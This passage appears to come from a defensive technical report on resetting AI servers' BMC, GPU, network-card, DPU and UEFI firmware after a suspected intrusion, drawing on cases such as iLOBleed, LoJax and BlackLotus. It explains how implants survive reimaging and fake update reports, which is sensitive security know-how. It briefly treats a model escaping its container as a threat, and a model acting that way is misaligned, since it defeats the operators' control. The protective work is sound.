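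Eclypsium and IBM disagree partly because they were measuring different things. Eclypsium scored how bad a successful attack would be and how easily someone could carry it out, regardless of whether anyone has. IBM gave weight to the absence of known attacks. Its private networks would help stop a compromised BMC from attacking other customers' controllers, but would do little to protect the next customer of the same machine. For a deployment holding valuable model weights, Eclypsium's rating seems the better guide.

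Eclypsium first wrote to IBM in September 2018, and IBM announced its new procedure the day before the research came out. Tech Monitor reported that Eclypsium still had unauthorised access to the bare-metal hardware on the morning of publication. The machine may simply not have gone through the new procedure yet, since IBM promised to reflash a BMC before the server's next rental.

Eclypsium chose IBM partly for convenience and stressed that other providers could have the same problem. In *After IBM SoftLayer fails to scrub bare-metal box firmware of any lurking* (2019), The Register suspected that the largest providers already reflashed their machines, and advised every provider to do so before each new rental. Cloudborne shows that a harmless change to BMC firmware survived one provider's procedure. Eclypsium did not install malicious code, although it had previously found weaknesses in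 Supermicro's update process that would have made this possible.

### iLOBleed and the update that never happened

An implant that did cause damage became public in December 2021. Amnpardaz, a security company in Tehran, had found it in iLO, HPE's brand of BMC, and named it iLOBleed. According to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*, attackers had been using it against Iranian organisations since 2020. They set it to erase the server's disks at intervals, so a server could lose its data again after its administrators reinstalled the operating system.

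The affected machines were HPE's Gen8 and Gen9 servers, which use version 4 of iLO. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* describes how the implant also blocked the obvious remedy, a BMC firmware update, while displaying the new version number as if the update had worked.

Amnpardaz's researchers noticed that an infected controller falsely displayed iLO version 2.55 but still had the login page from version 2.30, which HPE had since redesigned. This mistake was lucky for defenders, because the attackers could have copied the new page too.

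The main lesson for resets comes from the false version number. A BMC's report that it has installed an update comes from the software that the update is meant to replace. If that software is compromised, neither the report nor a later version check that relies on the same software is reliable.

The usual advice was therefore incomplete. *DIVD-2021-00039* (Hulshof, 2021), a notice from a Dutch group that reports security flaws, recommended updating iLO to HP's latest official release. HPE had fixed the underlying flaws in 2017, so the update would protect a clean controller, but an infected one could have ignored it and reported success. Security Affairs' *New iLOBleed Rootkit, the first time ever that malware targets iLO firmware* quotes Amnpardaz as writing that the implant "cannot be removed by firmware upgrades". To remove it, an administrator has to write the firmware by a route the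 implant does not control, or replace the hardware.

Amnpardaz, the main source for the case, did not name the victims or establish how the attackers first got in. According to The Record, they may have exploited old flaws in iLO or moved to it from an already infected host. The case is still unusually strong evidence, because Amnpardaz found the implant on servers that attackers had damaged and observed how it resisted removal.

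HPE's next generation, Gen10, added a hardware root of trust that checks iLO's firmware. In *HPE iLO 5 security*, Gazet, Perigaud and Czarny (2021) recall an earlier flaw in iLO's startup checks that let them load altered software. Eclypsium advises owners of Gen10 servers to block the installation of older firmware, which could bring back flaws that HPE has fixed.

### Signature checks on Supermicro's controllers

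Vendors sign BMC firmware, as drive makers sign drive firmware. The protection depends on the code that checks the signature, and Supermicro needed three attempts to fix its signature check.

In January 2025, Supermicro released fixes for three flaws found by NVIDIA's security researchers. One of them allowed an altered firmware image to pass as genuine. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) showed that the fix for this flaw was incomplete and that a different Supermicro motherboard had a similar weakness. Supermicro corrected both, but Ivanov and his colleagues at the security company Binarly got past the new checks too. Supermicro released a third set of fixes in January 2026, and *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) concluded that they worked.

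To use the flaws, an attacker needed to have administrator access to the BMC or trick an administrator into installing the altered image. The image would then survive a BMC restart and any reimaging of the host. On one of the two boards, the BMC's root of trust checked only the first program to run at startup, and Ivanov's altered software ran after it.

These experiments on real boards demonstrated persistence, but there is no public evidence that attackers have used the flaws. The US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed exploitation as "none" in the entries for the two September 2025 flaws, in GCVE (2025) and MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025).

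Ivanov noted two remaining weaknesses. Supermicro still used the same signing keys, although other checks now blocked the older, flawed firmware. On the second board, the X13SEM-F, Supermicro had added the new checks to the BMC's ordinary operating system instead of the protected environment that held the earlier ones, so an intruder with full control of the BMC might be able to bypass them. A signature check of this kind protects a healthy controller from a bad image, but offers much less assurance when someone tries to reflash one that is already compromised.

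Other vendors have also had trouble with the BMC's update process. IBM's *Security Bulletin* for its Power servers describes a 2026 flaw in that process that could let an attacker with administrator access run their own code. It's sensible to treat the updater as a part of the BMC that may itself be compromised.

### The flaw on CISA's list

MegaRAC, made by the firmware company AMI, is among the most widely used BMC software. In March 2025, Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC that lets anyone who can reach the management interface take full control without a password. On 25 June, CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* notes that this was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue.

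An intruder with that control could alter the firmware of the BMC or the host. CISA published no details of the attacks, and its notice does not indicate that anyone installed an implant. The listing is evidence that attackers gained access, or at least tried to, but whether they achieved persistence is unknown. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* records a deadline of 16 July for US federal agencies to apply the vendor's remedies or stop using the product.

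Installing the fix closes the vulnerability but does not undo changes an intruder has already made. If the controller was open to attack before it was patched, the operator should also restore its firmware, accounts and settings. Otherwise, an intruder may still be present after the reset.

### runZero's 2026 research

Moore's team at runZero collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors and converted much of the firmware into readable code. The researchers had several language models examine the same files, expecting agreement between models to filter out false alarms, and tested promising leads in simulation and on nine physical servers. The team confirmed 123 findings, nine of them critical and 14 high-risk, across 31 vendors. It also recorded 396 failed experiments.

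Most of the findings are useful only to someone who already has a valid login. The most serious are four combinations of flaws, in software from three vendors, that give an outsider administrator access without a login. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* names HPE, Dell, Supermicro and AMI products among those affected, and says technical details will follow as the vendors' disclosure periods end.

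One such disclosure is *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), which announced critical flaws in the open-source software OpenBMC on 15 September 2026. The flaws let attackers bypass OpenBMC's login and gain further privileges. They are in its version of IPMI, an old standard for managing servers remotely. Moore lists NVIDIA, Dell and Supermicro among the companies that build on OpenBMC, along with the largest cloud providers. A fix to the shared code protects their servers only after each company adds it to its own firmware and operators install that firmware.

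runZero also scanned the public internet and compared the results with a sample of devices inside company networks. A "password hash" in the table is a value calculated from a password, which an attacker can use to test guesses without trying to log in.

| Measure | Public internet | Inside company networks |
|---|---|---|
| Devices in the count | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| BMCs among them | 82,455 | 130,430 |
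| Exploitable without a password through flaws known before | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
| The same, including the new flaws | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |
| Gives out a password hash before login | 23,288 (18.6%) | 61,817 (47.4%) |

Another count in the same talk found 83,659 exposed BMCs among the 126,151 devices that answered the scan. More than a fifth of those devices were probably decoys meant to attract attackers. A separate survey by the security company Lava found far fewer exposed controllers. Mitchell (2026), in *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces*, reports that nearly 25,000 of them gave out information derived from a password. The two companies may have searched differently or counted different devices, so the totals are best read as rough estimates.

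These figures don't measure how many servers were compromised. In discussing Lava's survey, BTW Media distinguishes between reaching a controller, recovering its password, logging in to it, and compromising it. Persistence requires a further step, since an intruder can control a BMC briefly and leave nothing behind. Moore found that an attacker could often combine flaws to take control of the BMC's operating system, but that getting from there into the firmware was hard, and getting from the firmware into the host was even harder.

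Moore found one way for a change to persist without altering the firmware. On about four generations of controller, a saved configuration file could cause code to run whenever the BMC started, and resetting the controller did not clear the file. Moore rated this flaw as medium risk. A procedure that rewrites the firmware but keeps the old configuration could leave the intruder's code in place.

Moore cites the flaw on CISA's list and one implant, iLOBleed, as evidence of real attacks. That only one example is public suggests BMC implants are rare, but few security products can inspect a controller, so others may have gone unnoticed.

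### Keeping intruders away from the controller

The simplest precaution is to put the BMCs on a separate management network that only administrators can reach. This helps against both undiscovered flaws and known ones that haven't been fixed. Moore also recommends giving each BMC its own virtual network where possible, so that an intruder who takes over one controller cannot use it to attack the rest.

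On some servers the BMC shares a network port with the host, so it may not be isolated from traffic that the operator meant only for the host. Moore advises using a dedicated port. Software that has a legitimate reason to reach the BMC can also break this isolation. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) describes a flaw in Ironic, a tool that installs operating systems on physical servers. The flaw let users who were allowed to deploy a machine send commands to its BMC, even though they were not supposed to manage the controller.

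Network isolation also leaves the channels inside the server open. Moore's second recommendation, after disabling IPMI where the hardware allows it, is to turn off the host's access to the BMC, and some bare-metal providers already do this. For AI servers, it may be more valuable than network isolation, because an intruder who gets in through the model-serving software, or a model that escapes its container, starts on the host.

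The operator should block this access on the BMC's side. Moore also suggests preventing the host's operating system from loading the relevant drivers, but an intruder with administrator rights could reverse that. OpenBMC can restrict the host to an approved list of commands, but someone has to turn the restriction on. The host may have several internal channels to the BMC, and closing one leaves the others open. On the ASPEED chips that Cloudflare described, for example, the BMC's firmware has to disable the direct routes into its memory separately.

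Blocking the host prevents administrators from updating the BMC or changing its settings from the server's own operating system. That seems a minor drawback in a data centre with a working management network.

### Restoring a controller that may be compromised

The easiest way to reflash a BMC is to send it the new firmware and let it install the update. Administrators can do this remotely on thousands of servers. IBM's rule of reflashing even controllers that report the latest version makes this method much more useful, because it also overwrites altered firmware that has kept the same version number. But the BMC's existing software handles the update, so an implant like iLOBleed could fake it.

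Reflashing from outside avoids this problem. A technician connects a programmer to the flash chip, or a separate chip on the board rewrites it, while the BMC's own software is not running, so the new contents do not depend on the old software. This is the stronger choice after a suspected intrusion, but using a programmer requires skilled work at each machine, and a mistake can leave the server unable to start. Reflashing also fails if the technician rewrites only part of the flash and leaves an altered configuration or backup copy behind.

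With either method, the replacement firmware needs to include the latest security fixes. Otherwise, the intruder can return through the same flaw, even if the copy is clean.

It is safer to keep the host off while restoring the BMC, then use the clean BMC to reinstall the host. Otherwise, an intruder on the running host might rewrite the newly cleaned BMC, or a compromised BMC might tamper with a newly installed host. The host's UEFI firmware also has to be sound before the host starts, because it too may be able to reach the BMC.

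A BMC can keep its accounts and settings through a firmware update, so they need to be handled separately. Deleting unknown accounts, generating new passwords and reloading the settings from a trusted copy takes little time, so there is a good case for doing it at every reset. The operator should save the logs to another machine before erasing them, in case investigators need them.

Changing the visible passwords may not be enough. In one version of Huawei's BMC software, Moore found a built-in key with full administrator rights that survived a password reset. A factory reset can also restore a weak password. Moore's team identified 694 HPE controllers in service, at 84 organisations, that still used their factory passwords, nearly all of them older models. Compromised firmware could undo any of these changes, so the operator should restore the firmware first and then set new passwords.

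Replacing the board removes the controller, its flash and any physical modification to either. It is the best remedy if nobody can reflash the chip from outside, or if the operator suspects hardware tampering. On HPE's servers, iLO is built into the motherboard, as SecurityWeek notes, so replacing it means replacing the whole board. That is expensive and puts the server out of use for longer, so it is hard to justify as a routine step. A spare board may also arrive with outdated firmware or come from another machine, so it needs reflashing and new passwords before it goes into service.

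## Restoring GPUs and network cards

Once the management controller is clean, the next step is to restore the GPUs and network cards. Both start on their own processors before the server's operating system loads, and both can read and write the host's main memory. A recent data-centre GPU receives much of its firmware from the host each time the driver starts, while a DPU, a type of network card, stores an entire operating system.

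### What a GPU stores and what it loads

Much of the public information about how NVIDIA's GPUs start comes from the developers of an open-source Linux driver. A flash chip on the card holds the VBIOS, the GPU's startup firmware. For one GPU from NVIDIA's 2020 Ampere generation, the Linux kernel documentation's *VBIOS* page lists an image in the standard PC format, a program that displays graphics during startup, and two sections of secure firmware. After each GPU reset, the secure firmware checks other code before loading it onto the GPU's small internal processors, according to another page of the documentation.

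Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, which include the H100 and B300, have a dedicated security processor as their root of trust. It starts as soon as the GPU has power and first runs code from read-only memory inside the chip, which no software can rewrite.

Another internal processor, the GSP, handles setup and management work that the driver used to do on the server's main processor. NVIDIA's documentation for version 550.78 of its Linux driver lists the A100, L40 and H100 among the GPUs that use it by default. The GSP's firmware comes from files on the host's disk, so reimaging replaces it. But the GSP may have run other code by then. Open-IOV's *GPU Firmware*, a community wiki page, describes the GSP starting from a copy in the card's flash at power-up and again when the driver loads.

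The GPU also keeps settings in its InfoROM. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* explains that each setting has an active value, which applies now, and a persistent value, which applies from the next start. Checking only the active values may therefore miss a change that will take effect only after the reset.

| Item | Where it is | What restores it |
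|---|---|---|
| First code of the security processor (Hopper and Blackwell) | Read-only memory in the chip | Nothing needs to, since software cannot change it |
| VBIOS | Flash chip on the card | Reflashing |
| Settings for error correction, GPU sharing between virtual machines, confidential computing and links between GPUs | InfoROM | Setting each value again |
| GSP firmware and the program that loads it (Hopper and Blackwell) | Files on the host's disk | Reimaging |

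The settings matter even though they contain no code. Confidential computing, for example, protects a program's data on the GPU from the host. If someone turned it off during one run and the reset did not turn it back on, the next run would lack that protection.

### How signed firmware limits the host

An intruder with administrator rights can replace the GPU firmware files on the host's disk, but the GPU should reject an altered file. On Hopper and Blackwell, the driver waits for the security processor to finish starting up, then sends it the location of a small loader program, a hash (a fingerprint of the contents), a public key and a digital signature. The security processor checks these and starts the loader, which checks and starts the GSP's firmware.

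As with drive firmware, an intruder would need the manufacturer's private key to sign an altered file. The driver supplies the public key along with the firmware, so the security processor also has to check that this key is NVIDIA's. Chips with this kind of check normally compare the key with a fingerprint fixed in the hardware.

Ampere GPUs use a longer sequence, in which the driver extracts code from the VBIOS and coordinates several internal processors. The newer design gives the driver less to do, which probably leaves fewer opportunities for mistakes.

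The GPU also needs to reject old firmware versions with known flaws, because their signatures are still valid. The signature on a firmware file doesn't cover the settings in the InfoROM.

### Vendor advisories on GPU firmware

NVIDIA published several relevant fixes in 2025 and 2026. In March 2025, the UAE Cyber Security Council circulated a notice about two flaws in boards carrying eight Hopper GPUs. *FKIE_CVE-2025-23301* (2025), listed by Luxembourg's computer-incident response centre, CIRCL, covers a VBIOS flaw from September 2025, and GCVE (2025) describes a similar one in another component, the LS10. The latest, from March 2026, appears in NVD's *CVE-2025-33242 Detail*.

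| Date | Component | What the flaw allowed | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Management controller on the GPU board | A BMC administrator could become its administrator too | Running code, changing data, stopping the system |
| March 2025 | VBIOS | A customer with ordinary access to the GPU could write to an unsupported register | Stopping the system |
| September 2025 | VBIOS | An attacker could set an unsafe level of debugging access | Stopping the system |
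| September 2025 | LS10 | An attacker could set an unsafe level of debugging access | Stopping the system |
| March 2026 | Microcontroller in B300 systems | An attacker could change unsupported registers | Stopping the system, changing data |

The two flaws from March 2025 are the most relevant to a reset. The first could have let an intruder in the server's BMC move on to the GPU board's controller, so an operator who suspects the BMC should restore both. The second required only the access that a cloud customer has to a rented GPU, and a model that can run its own code on a GPU might have similar access. But its listed effect was stopping the system, which is much less serious than rewriting the VBIOS.

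None of these advisories reports an implant that survived a power cycle. CISA recorded no exploitation of the LS10 flaw, and GCVE (2026) shows the same assessment for the B300 flaw. But CISA made each assessment within hours of publication, so neither rules out later attacks.

More serious flaws have appeared in DGX Spark, a desktop machine. In November 2025, the UAE Cyber Security Council reported a critical flaw that gave privileged users access to protected areas of the main chip and might have let them run code there. *CVE-2026-47626* (2026), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes another possible way to run code, through the system firmware. These flaws are a reason to examine the vendor's firmware closely, though they don't show that data-centre GPUs have the same problem.

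Few of NVIDIA's security bulletins are about data-centre GPU firmware. Vulners, a site that collects security notices, lists 50 NVIDIA bulletins from November 2025 to June 2026, and only the B300 bulletin is plainly about firmware on data-centre GPU boards. Most of the others cover AI software and drivers.

### Has anyone hidden an implant in a GPU?

No one has publicly documented a persistent GPU implant in real use. Researchers have run malicious code on GPUs, and intruders have broken into servers through GPU drivers, but neither requires changing what the GPU stores permanently.

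The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) describes an attack that started on a workstation GPU and gained full administrator rights on the host. Rowhammer attacks read the same memory locations so often that bits in neighbouring locations change. GPUThor did this despite error correction, which is supposed to repair such changes. The changed bits are in volatile memory and disappear when the power is cut, but anything the attacker then did as administrator could last much longer.

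*FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026) reports unlocking the full computing performance and 64 GB of memory on the CMP 170HX, a card NVIDIA sold with much of its A100-class chip's capability disabled. This is a good reason not to treat a GPU's built-in restrictions as unbreakable, but unlocking a card is different from planting code that runs again after a power cycle.

The closest real-world case came to light in December 2026, when NHN Cloud, a South Korean cloud company, announced that intruders had exploited flaws in NVIDIA GPU drivers to break into its hypervisor, the software that runs customers' virtual machines. According to TMTPost's *英伟达GPU被曝存在漏洞*, the first attempt came on 29 November at a data centre in Gwangju that is central to the company's AI services. The intruders installed malicious code, and some customers' virtual servers showed signs of communicating with outside machines.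 NHN Cloud had not confirmed any leak of personal information. It described an attack on drivers and the hypervisor, both of which reimaging replaces, and mentioned no firmware implant. Control of the hypervisor could still give an intruder the access needed to attack firmware, so the affected machines warrant a deeper reset.

Smith and Ingram's survey of threats to AI hardware also contains no example of a firmware implant in a GPU. It lists malicious circuits added during manufacturing, interception of data travelling to and from the GPU, and measurements that reveal secrets indirectly.

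How much this absence shows depends on how likely someone would be to find and report an implant if one existed. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders would expose one such operation in ten. Someone who initially put the chance of an ongoing operation at 10% should lower it only to about 9% after seeing no reports.

The chance of discovery is probably low. Even the Linux driver's developers, who work with the VBIOS directly, write that it is "not clear" why the secure firmware has two separate sections. Security products seldom inspect the inside of a GPU, and only a few outsiders study its firmware. NVIDIA's acknowledgements page credits one of them, Alex Matrosov, for four flaws from 2026, including the DGX Spark flaw in INCIBE's entry. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (October 2026) reported a demonstration with NVIDIA in which compromised infrastructure could affect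 a model's reasoning without ordinary security tools detecting it. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject, but the lack of visibility is a real problem.

A better reason to think GPU implants are rare is that attackers have easier options. Signature checks make the GPU's firmware difficult to alter, whereas a driver flaw or a weak BMC password can give an intruder control of the same server. For most operators, the BMC deserves attention first. This is less reassuring for an operator defending valuable weights against a state, which has the resources to attack the firmware anyway.

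### Restoring a GPU

Reimaging the host replaces the GPU driver and the firmware files the driver sends to the GPU. Cutting the mains power clears the GPU's working memory, including data left by earlier programs. The operator can then reflash the VBIOS and the GPU board's controller through the clean BMC, including any whose reported version is already correct.

Reflashing doesn't change the settings stored in a GPU's InfoROM, so the operator should keep a list of the intended settings and check both the active and persistent values against it after the reset. GPU attestation can add evidence about the firmware. If a GPU gives inconsistent results, replacing it is expensive but safer than returning it to a machine that holds valuable weights.

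### What researchers did to network cards in 2010 and 2011

Network cards have a longer public record of attacks than GPUs. In 2010, researchers at ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, showed that an attacker could take full control of some Broadcom NetXtreme cards by sending them network traffic, without logging in. The flaw was in remote management firmware that ran on the card's own processor. The researchers then used the card to add a backdoor to the host's running operating system. Duflot, Perez and Morin summarise this attack in *What if you can't trust your network card?* and present a way to detect similar ones.

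The attack worked only if an administrator had turned on the card's secure remote management feature. CERT Coordination Center's *Broadcom NetXtreme management firmware ASF buffer overflow* (2010) lists ten affected chip models and notes that the feature was usually off by default. Broadcom sent corrected firmware to computer makers, and administrators could disable the feature or block the traffic it used. Duflot and his colleagues took over a running card but didn't report altering its stored firmware, so their work doesn't show that an attacker's control would persist.

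*Closer to metal* (Delugré, 2011) demonstrated persistence on the same family of cards. Delugré, a researcher at the French company Sogeti, wrote new firmware and stored it in the card's non-volatile memory, and the card then ran it at every start. The card used checksums to detect accidental damage but did not verify that the firmware came from Broadcom. Reimaging the host or cutting the power would have left the new firmware in place, and only reflashing or replacing the card would have removed it.

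This was a laboratory result on cards common in ordinary PCs. bit-tech's *Researcher develops NIC rootkit* reported no known attacks of this type at the time, and raised the possibility that someone could alter cards at the factory.

Duflot's team also built a detector called NAVIS that ran on the host and monitored the card's processor one instruction at a time. It checked for code running in the wrong part of the card's memory, code that differed from a known good copy, and functions that returned to the wrong place. In the tests, it caught all three kinds of attack and raised no alarms during ordinary use.

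NAVIS used one of the host's processor cores continuously. With NAVIS running, ordinary traffic still reached 250,000 packets a second, but throughput for packets that the management firmware had to examine fell from about 11,000 a second to about 250. NAVIS also had to be adapted to each model of card, and it could miss attacks that changed only data.

The larger problem for a reset is that NAVIS assumed the card's firmware was good when monitoring began, which may not be true of a card being reset. Duflot and colleagues proposed checking the firmware at startup with a TPM and having a trusted driver reload it from a file on the host. But some cards first run built-in code that nobody can update, so an attacker could exploit a flaw in that code before the new firmware loads.

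### Signatures and memory protection

Many makers of data-centre network cards now sign their firmware, as drive makers do. A card that checks the signature should reject an image like Delugré's. Protection varies by model and configuration, and older cards can wait longer for fixes. In a September 2025 advisory on NVIDIA's network products, the UAE Cyber Security Council listed the fix for the ConnectX-4 Lx as pending.

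Memory protection limits the damage if a card is compromised anyway. Network cards copy data directly to and from the host's main memory, which is how the 2010 attack reached the operating system. An IOMMU, a hardware unit now common in servers, blocks each device from accessing memory that the operating system hasn't assigned to it.

Even with an IOMMU, a compromised card can still read, change or drop the network traffic that passes through it, and it may be able to attack other devices in the server. Encrypting traffic between the host and the machines it communicates with removes most of the risk to network traffic. Encryption is especially important for a server that loads its operating system or weights over the network, because everything it will run passes through the card. The host controls the IOMMU, so the operator should confirm that the restored system has turned it on.

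### Why a card may stay on through a reboot

A server's power supplies deliver a small amount of standby power whenever they have mains electricity. This keeps the BMC running and can also keep a network card listening for a message to switch the server on. Delugré found that one such card could send and receive traffic with the computer shut down. Duflot's team noted that management functions on these cards work even when the operating system is broken, switched off or missing.

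Rebooting the host may therefore leave the card's working memory powered, even if the card's code restarts. On Delugré's card, for instance, a reset signal from the host made the processor reload its firmware from storage. But restarting a processor doesn't necessarily erase all its memory, and a reset signal may not reach every processor on a more complicated card. A DPU can keep its own operating system running while the host reboots.

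As with the BMC, only cutting the mains supply is certain to clear a card's working memory, because a power cycle by command leaves standby power connected. In a large data centre, the operator can use remotely switched power outlets instead of sending a technician to each machine. The operator should then reflash the card.

### Why a DPU needs its own reset

A DPU can hold everything an operator would worry about on an ordinary server: accounts, files, programs, firmware and settings. NVIDIA's BlueField-3 also has its own BMC, so a server with a BlueField-3 has at least four computers to restore: the host, the server's BMC, the DPU and the DPU's BMC.

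Reimaging the host doesn't touch the DPU's operating system, so a program stored as a file on the DPU could survive any number of host reinstallations without altering any firmware. This makes persistence much easier than on a plain network card, where an intruder would have to replace signed firmware. A DPU can also sit between the host and the network, so a program there may be able to watch or change the host's traffic.

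The simplest remedy is to leave DPUs out of servers that don't need them. Where DPUs are useful, the operator can treat each one as a separate stateless server, with its own trusted images, passwords and reset procedure.

### Reprovisioning a BlueField card

NVIDIA's *Bare-metal Reprovisioning* describes such a procedure for BlueField-3 and later cards. The procedure works only in "DPU mode", in which the card runs its own operating system. An operator who uses the card as an ordinary network card needs another method.

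The procedure relies on two "golden images", which are known-good copies of the DPU's UEFI and network firmware. The card's own BMC keeps them in non-volatile memory, usually from the time of manufacture. They contain enough to start the card and connect it to the network, where it fetches the full operating system from a server the operator has prepared.

1. An administrator starts the procedure from inside the DPU's BMC. It stops immediately unless the card's connection to the host is in reset, so the host cannot use the card in the meantime.
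2. The BMC reads the golden images from its memory and installs the UEFI, then the network firmware.
3. The DPU starts from the network and installs its operating system, along with another copy of the network firmware.
4. The BMC waits for messages reporting that the firmware update has finished, that the installation has finished and that the new system is running.
5. A final hard reset of the DPU activates the network firmware from step 3. An administrator can postpone this, but then has to power-cycle the card to complete the procedure.

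By default, the BMC allows up to 15 minutes for the golden images and up to 60 minutes for starting from the network.

| What the procedure restores | Where the good copy is | Who can replace that copy |
|---|---|---|
| DPU's UEFI | Memory of the DPU's BMC | Anyone with full administrator rights on that BMC, or a suitable login to Redfish, its web-based management interface |
| Basic network firmware | Memory of the DPU's BMC | The same people |
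| DPU's operating system and final network firmware | A server on the network | Whoever controls that server |
| Firmware of the DPU's BMC | Outside the procedure | Does not apply |

The procedure therefore assumes that the DPU's BMC is sound. This is reasonable when repairing a failed card, and NVIDIA presents the card's ability to restore itself without outside equipment as an advantage. After an intrusion, the assumption is a weakness because an attacker who controlled the BMC could have replaced the golden images, and the same BMC runs the recovery and reports the result. Signature checks on the card, if the operator has enabled them, would limit what a replacement image could contain.

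Updating the golden images doesn't always replace them. If the new image has the same version as the stored one, the BMC skips the update unless the administrator forces it. For the network firmware, NVIDIA takes the version from the file's name, so a matching version doesn't show that the contents match. The BMC can also report a SHA-256 hash of each image, which is a much better check, but only for images installed after an upgrade to BMC version 24.07-14 or later. Because the hash comes from the BMC being checked, a compromised BMC could report a false one.

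The success messages are weak evidence for a similar reason. The DPU's new operating system can write its own entries in the log that the BMC monitors. The messages can reveal a failed installation, but they don't show that the installed system was genuine.

If an operator suspects that the DPU is compromised, they should first restore its BMC by a route that doesn't depend on the BMC's existing software, and give it new passwords. They should then force fresh copies of both golden images onto it, even if the versions match, and run the procedure with an operating system image from a trusted server. BlueField can also let the server's root of trust disconnect the card's BMC and the DPU from the management network, which would help to isolate them between the steps that need a connection. These connections are on by default. If the host's BMC turns off the management interface, it stays off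 through later BMC reboots and system cold starts, so the operator also has to check this setting during the reset.

Forcing an update of a golden image takes one to three minutes, so an operator can reasonably do it at every reset. Restoring the DPU's BMC from outside is much more work. If that isn't practical, replacing the card is safer after a suspected intrusion.

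## Booting again and reloading the weights

Once the components are clean, the server can boot again. Each program in the boot sequence loads the next, often after checking its signature. An altered program can change anything that starts after it. Reinstalling the operating system therefore gives little protection if the UEFI firmware is compromised, and the same is true of reloading the right weights under a compromised operating system.

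### From power-on to a loaded model

UEFI is the first large program to run on the main processor. On many servers, the processor first checks the opening part of UEFI against a key fingerprint fixed in the hardware. UEFI then prepares the memory and devices and works through a list of startup entries in its settings. Each entry points to a small program called a bootloader, which loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. The operating system then starts the model-serving software, which loads the weights.

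Secure Boot protects the middle of this chain. When an administrator has turned it on, UEFI starts a bootloader only if its signature is authorised by one database and not forbidden by another, called DBX (CERT Coordination Center, *Microsoft-signed UEFI shim bootloaders vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass*, 2026). DBX is necessary because a flawed program keeps its valid signature, as flawed GPU firmware does. The bootloader normally checks the kernel in a similar way. Secure Boot doesn't cover the model-serving software or the weights.

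A server can load its bootloader from a local disk or fetch it by network boot. Quarkslab, a French security company, describes how network boot works. The server requests an address and a list of boot servers from the network, then downloads a small program from one of them. If Secure Boot is on, UEFI checks that program before running it. The program then downloads the rest of the operating system, or another program that does so. Data centre operators like this method because one central copy can supply hundreds or thousands of machines.

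| Link in the chain | Where it comes from | What checks it | Who could have altered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UEFI | Flash on the motherboard | The processor or a root of trust, on servers that have this protection | An intruder who got past the flash's write protection or controlled the BMC; the supply chain |
| Startup entries and Secure Boot settings | UEFI settings memory | Usually nothing beyond the firmware's own rules | An administrator on an earlier run, or anyone who gained the same rights |
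| Bootloader and kernel | Disk or boot server | Secure Boot | Anyone who could write to the disk or boot server, if they had a program with an accepted signature |
| Model-serving software | Operating-system image or container | Only the checks the operator adds | Anyone who could change the image or the packages in it |
| Weights | Central storage or a local cache | Only the checks the operator adds | Anyone who could write to the storage; anyone who influenced training |

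A valid signature shows that a bootloader came from an accepted signer, but not that the operator chose it. Many servers accept anything signed with Microsoft's certificate for third-party software, which includes the bootloaders of many Linux versions. An operator can replace the standard certificates with their own, so that the server starts only images they have signed. This suits a stateless deployment, which needs very few images. It takes some care, because some plug-in cards have startup code that won't run without Microsoft's certificate.

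### LoJax and MoonBounce

LoJax was the first UEFI implant found in a real attack. The security company ESET described it in September 2018 and attributed it to Sednit, a group that US officials link to Russian military intelligence. While investigating altered copies of LoJack, a legitimate anti-theft program, ESET found tools on victims' computers for reading and rewriting UEFI flash. The attackers had used them successfully in at least one case.

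Each time the computer started, LoJax put a malicious Windows program back on the disk, so it survived reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk. The attackers' tools worked only where the flash memory had weak or misconfigured protection. ESET advised victims to reflash UEFI with a clean copy, or to replace the motherboard if they couldn't.

In January 2022, Kaspersky described MoonBounce, a stealthier implant that its firmware scanner had found on a single machine. The attackers had altered an existing part of UEFI instead of adding a new one, and the later stages ran only in memory, so the infection left no trace on the disk. Wiping or replacing the disk would not have removed the implant, which was stored in flash memory. Kaspersky attributed MoonBounce to APT41, a Chinese-speaking group, but could not establish how the attackers had gained access to the flash.

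Secure Boot is a poor defence against implants of this kind. It normally checks programs that UEFI loads from elsewhere and treats the code in UEFI's own flash as trusted. The processor's check of the firmware is more relevant, if the manufacturer has turned it on and it covers the altered part of the firmware.

Both implants attacked Windows computers. Most AI servers run Linux, but an attacker can write an implant for that too. In November 2024, ESET found a Linux bootkit called Bootkitty. A bootkit is malware that runs before the operating system starts. Students on a South Korean security course had written Bootkitty, and nobody had used it in an attack.

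On many servers, a reset can remove a UEFI implant by having a clean BMC write a good copy of UEFI to the flash while the main processor is off. NVIDIA estimates that updating UEFI on a B300 server takes nine minutes, so a deployment that resets once a day could do this every time. As with the BMC, the good copy has to include the latest security fixes.

The operator should handle UEFI's settings separately by restoring the startup entries, confirming that Secure Boot is on and comparing both signature databases with a trusted list. Loading the factory defaults is not always enough, because they may include an old forbidden-signature database (DBX) that permits bootloaders Microsoft has since revoked. In that case, the operator must install the latest DBX update.

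### BlackLotus and the key it left behind

BlackLotus ran at almost the same moment in the startup process but was stored on the disk. Somebody had been selling it on criminal forums for $5,000 since at least October 2022. Late that year, ESET noticed one BlackLotus component, a program for downloading other malware, on customers' computers. This led its researchers to the installers, and they published an analysis in March 2023.

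The malware could start on a fully updated Windows 11 computer with Secure Boot turned on. It brought its own copy of an old Windows startup program with a known flaw. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in January 2022, but the old program still had a valid signature and Microsoft had not yet added it to DBX.

BlackLotus kept its files in the small disk partition that holds the bootloader. A full wipe removes them, but an installer that reformats only the main Windows partition may not. BlackLotus also added the attackers' own key to a list of accepted keys in the computer's UEFI settings memory, which a disk wipe doesn't erase. The key runs no code, but the computer could still accept a bootloader that the attackers had signed with it. ESET therefore told victims to delete the key as well as reinstall Windows.

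| | LoJax | MoonBounce | BlackLotus |
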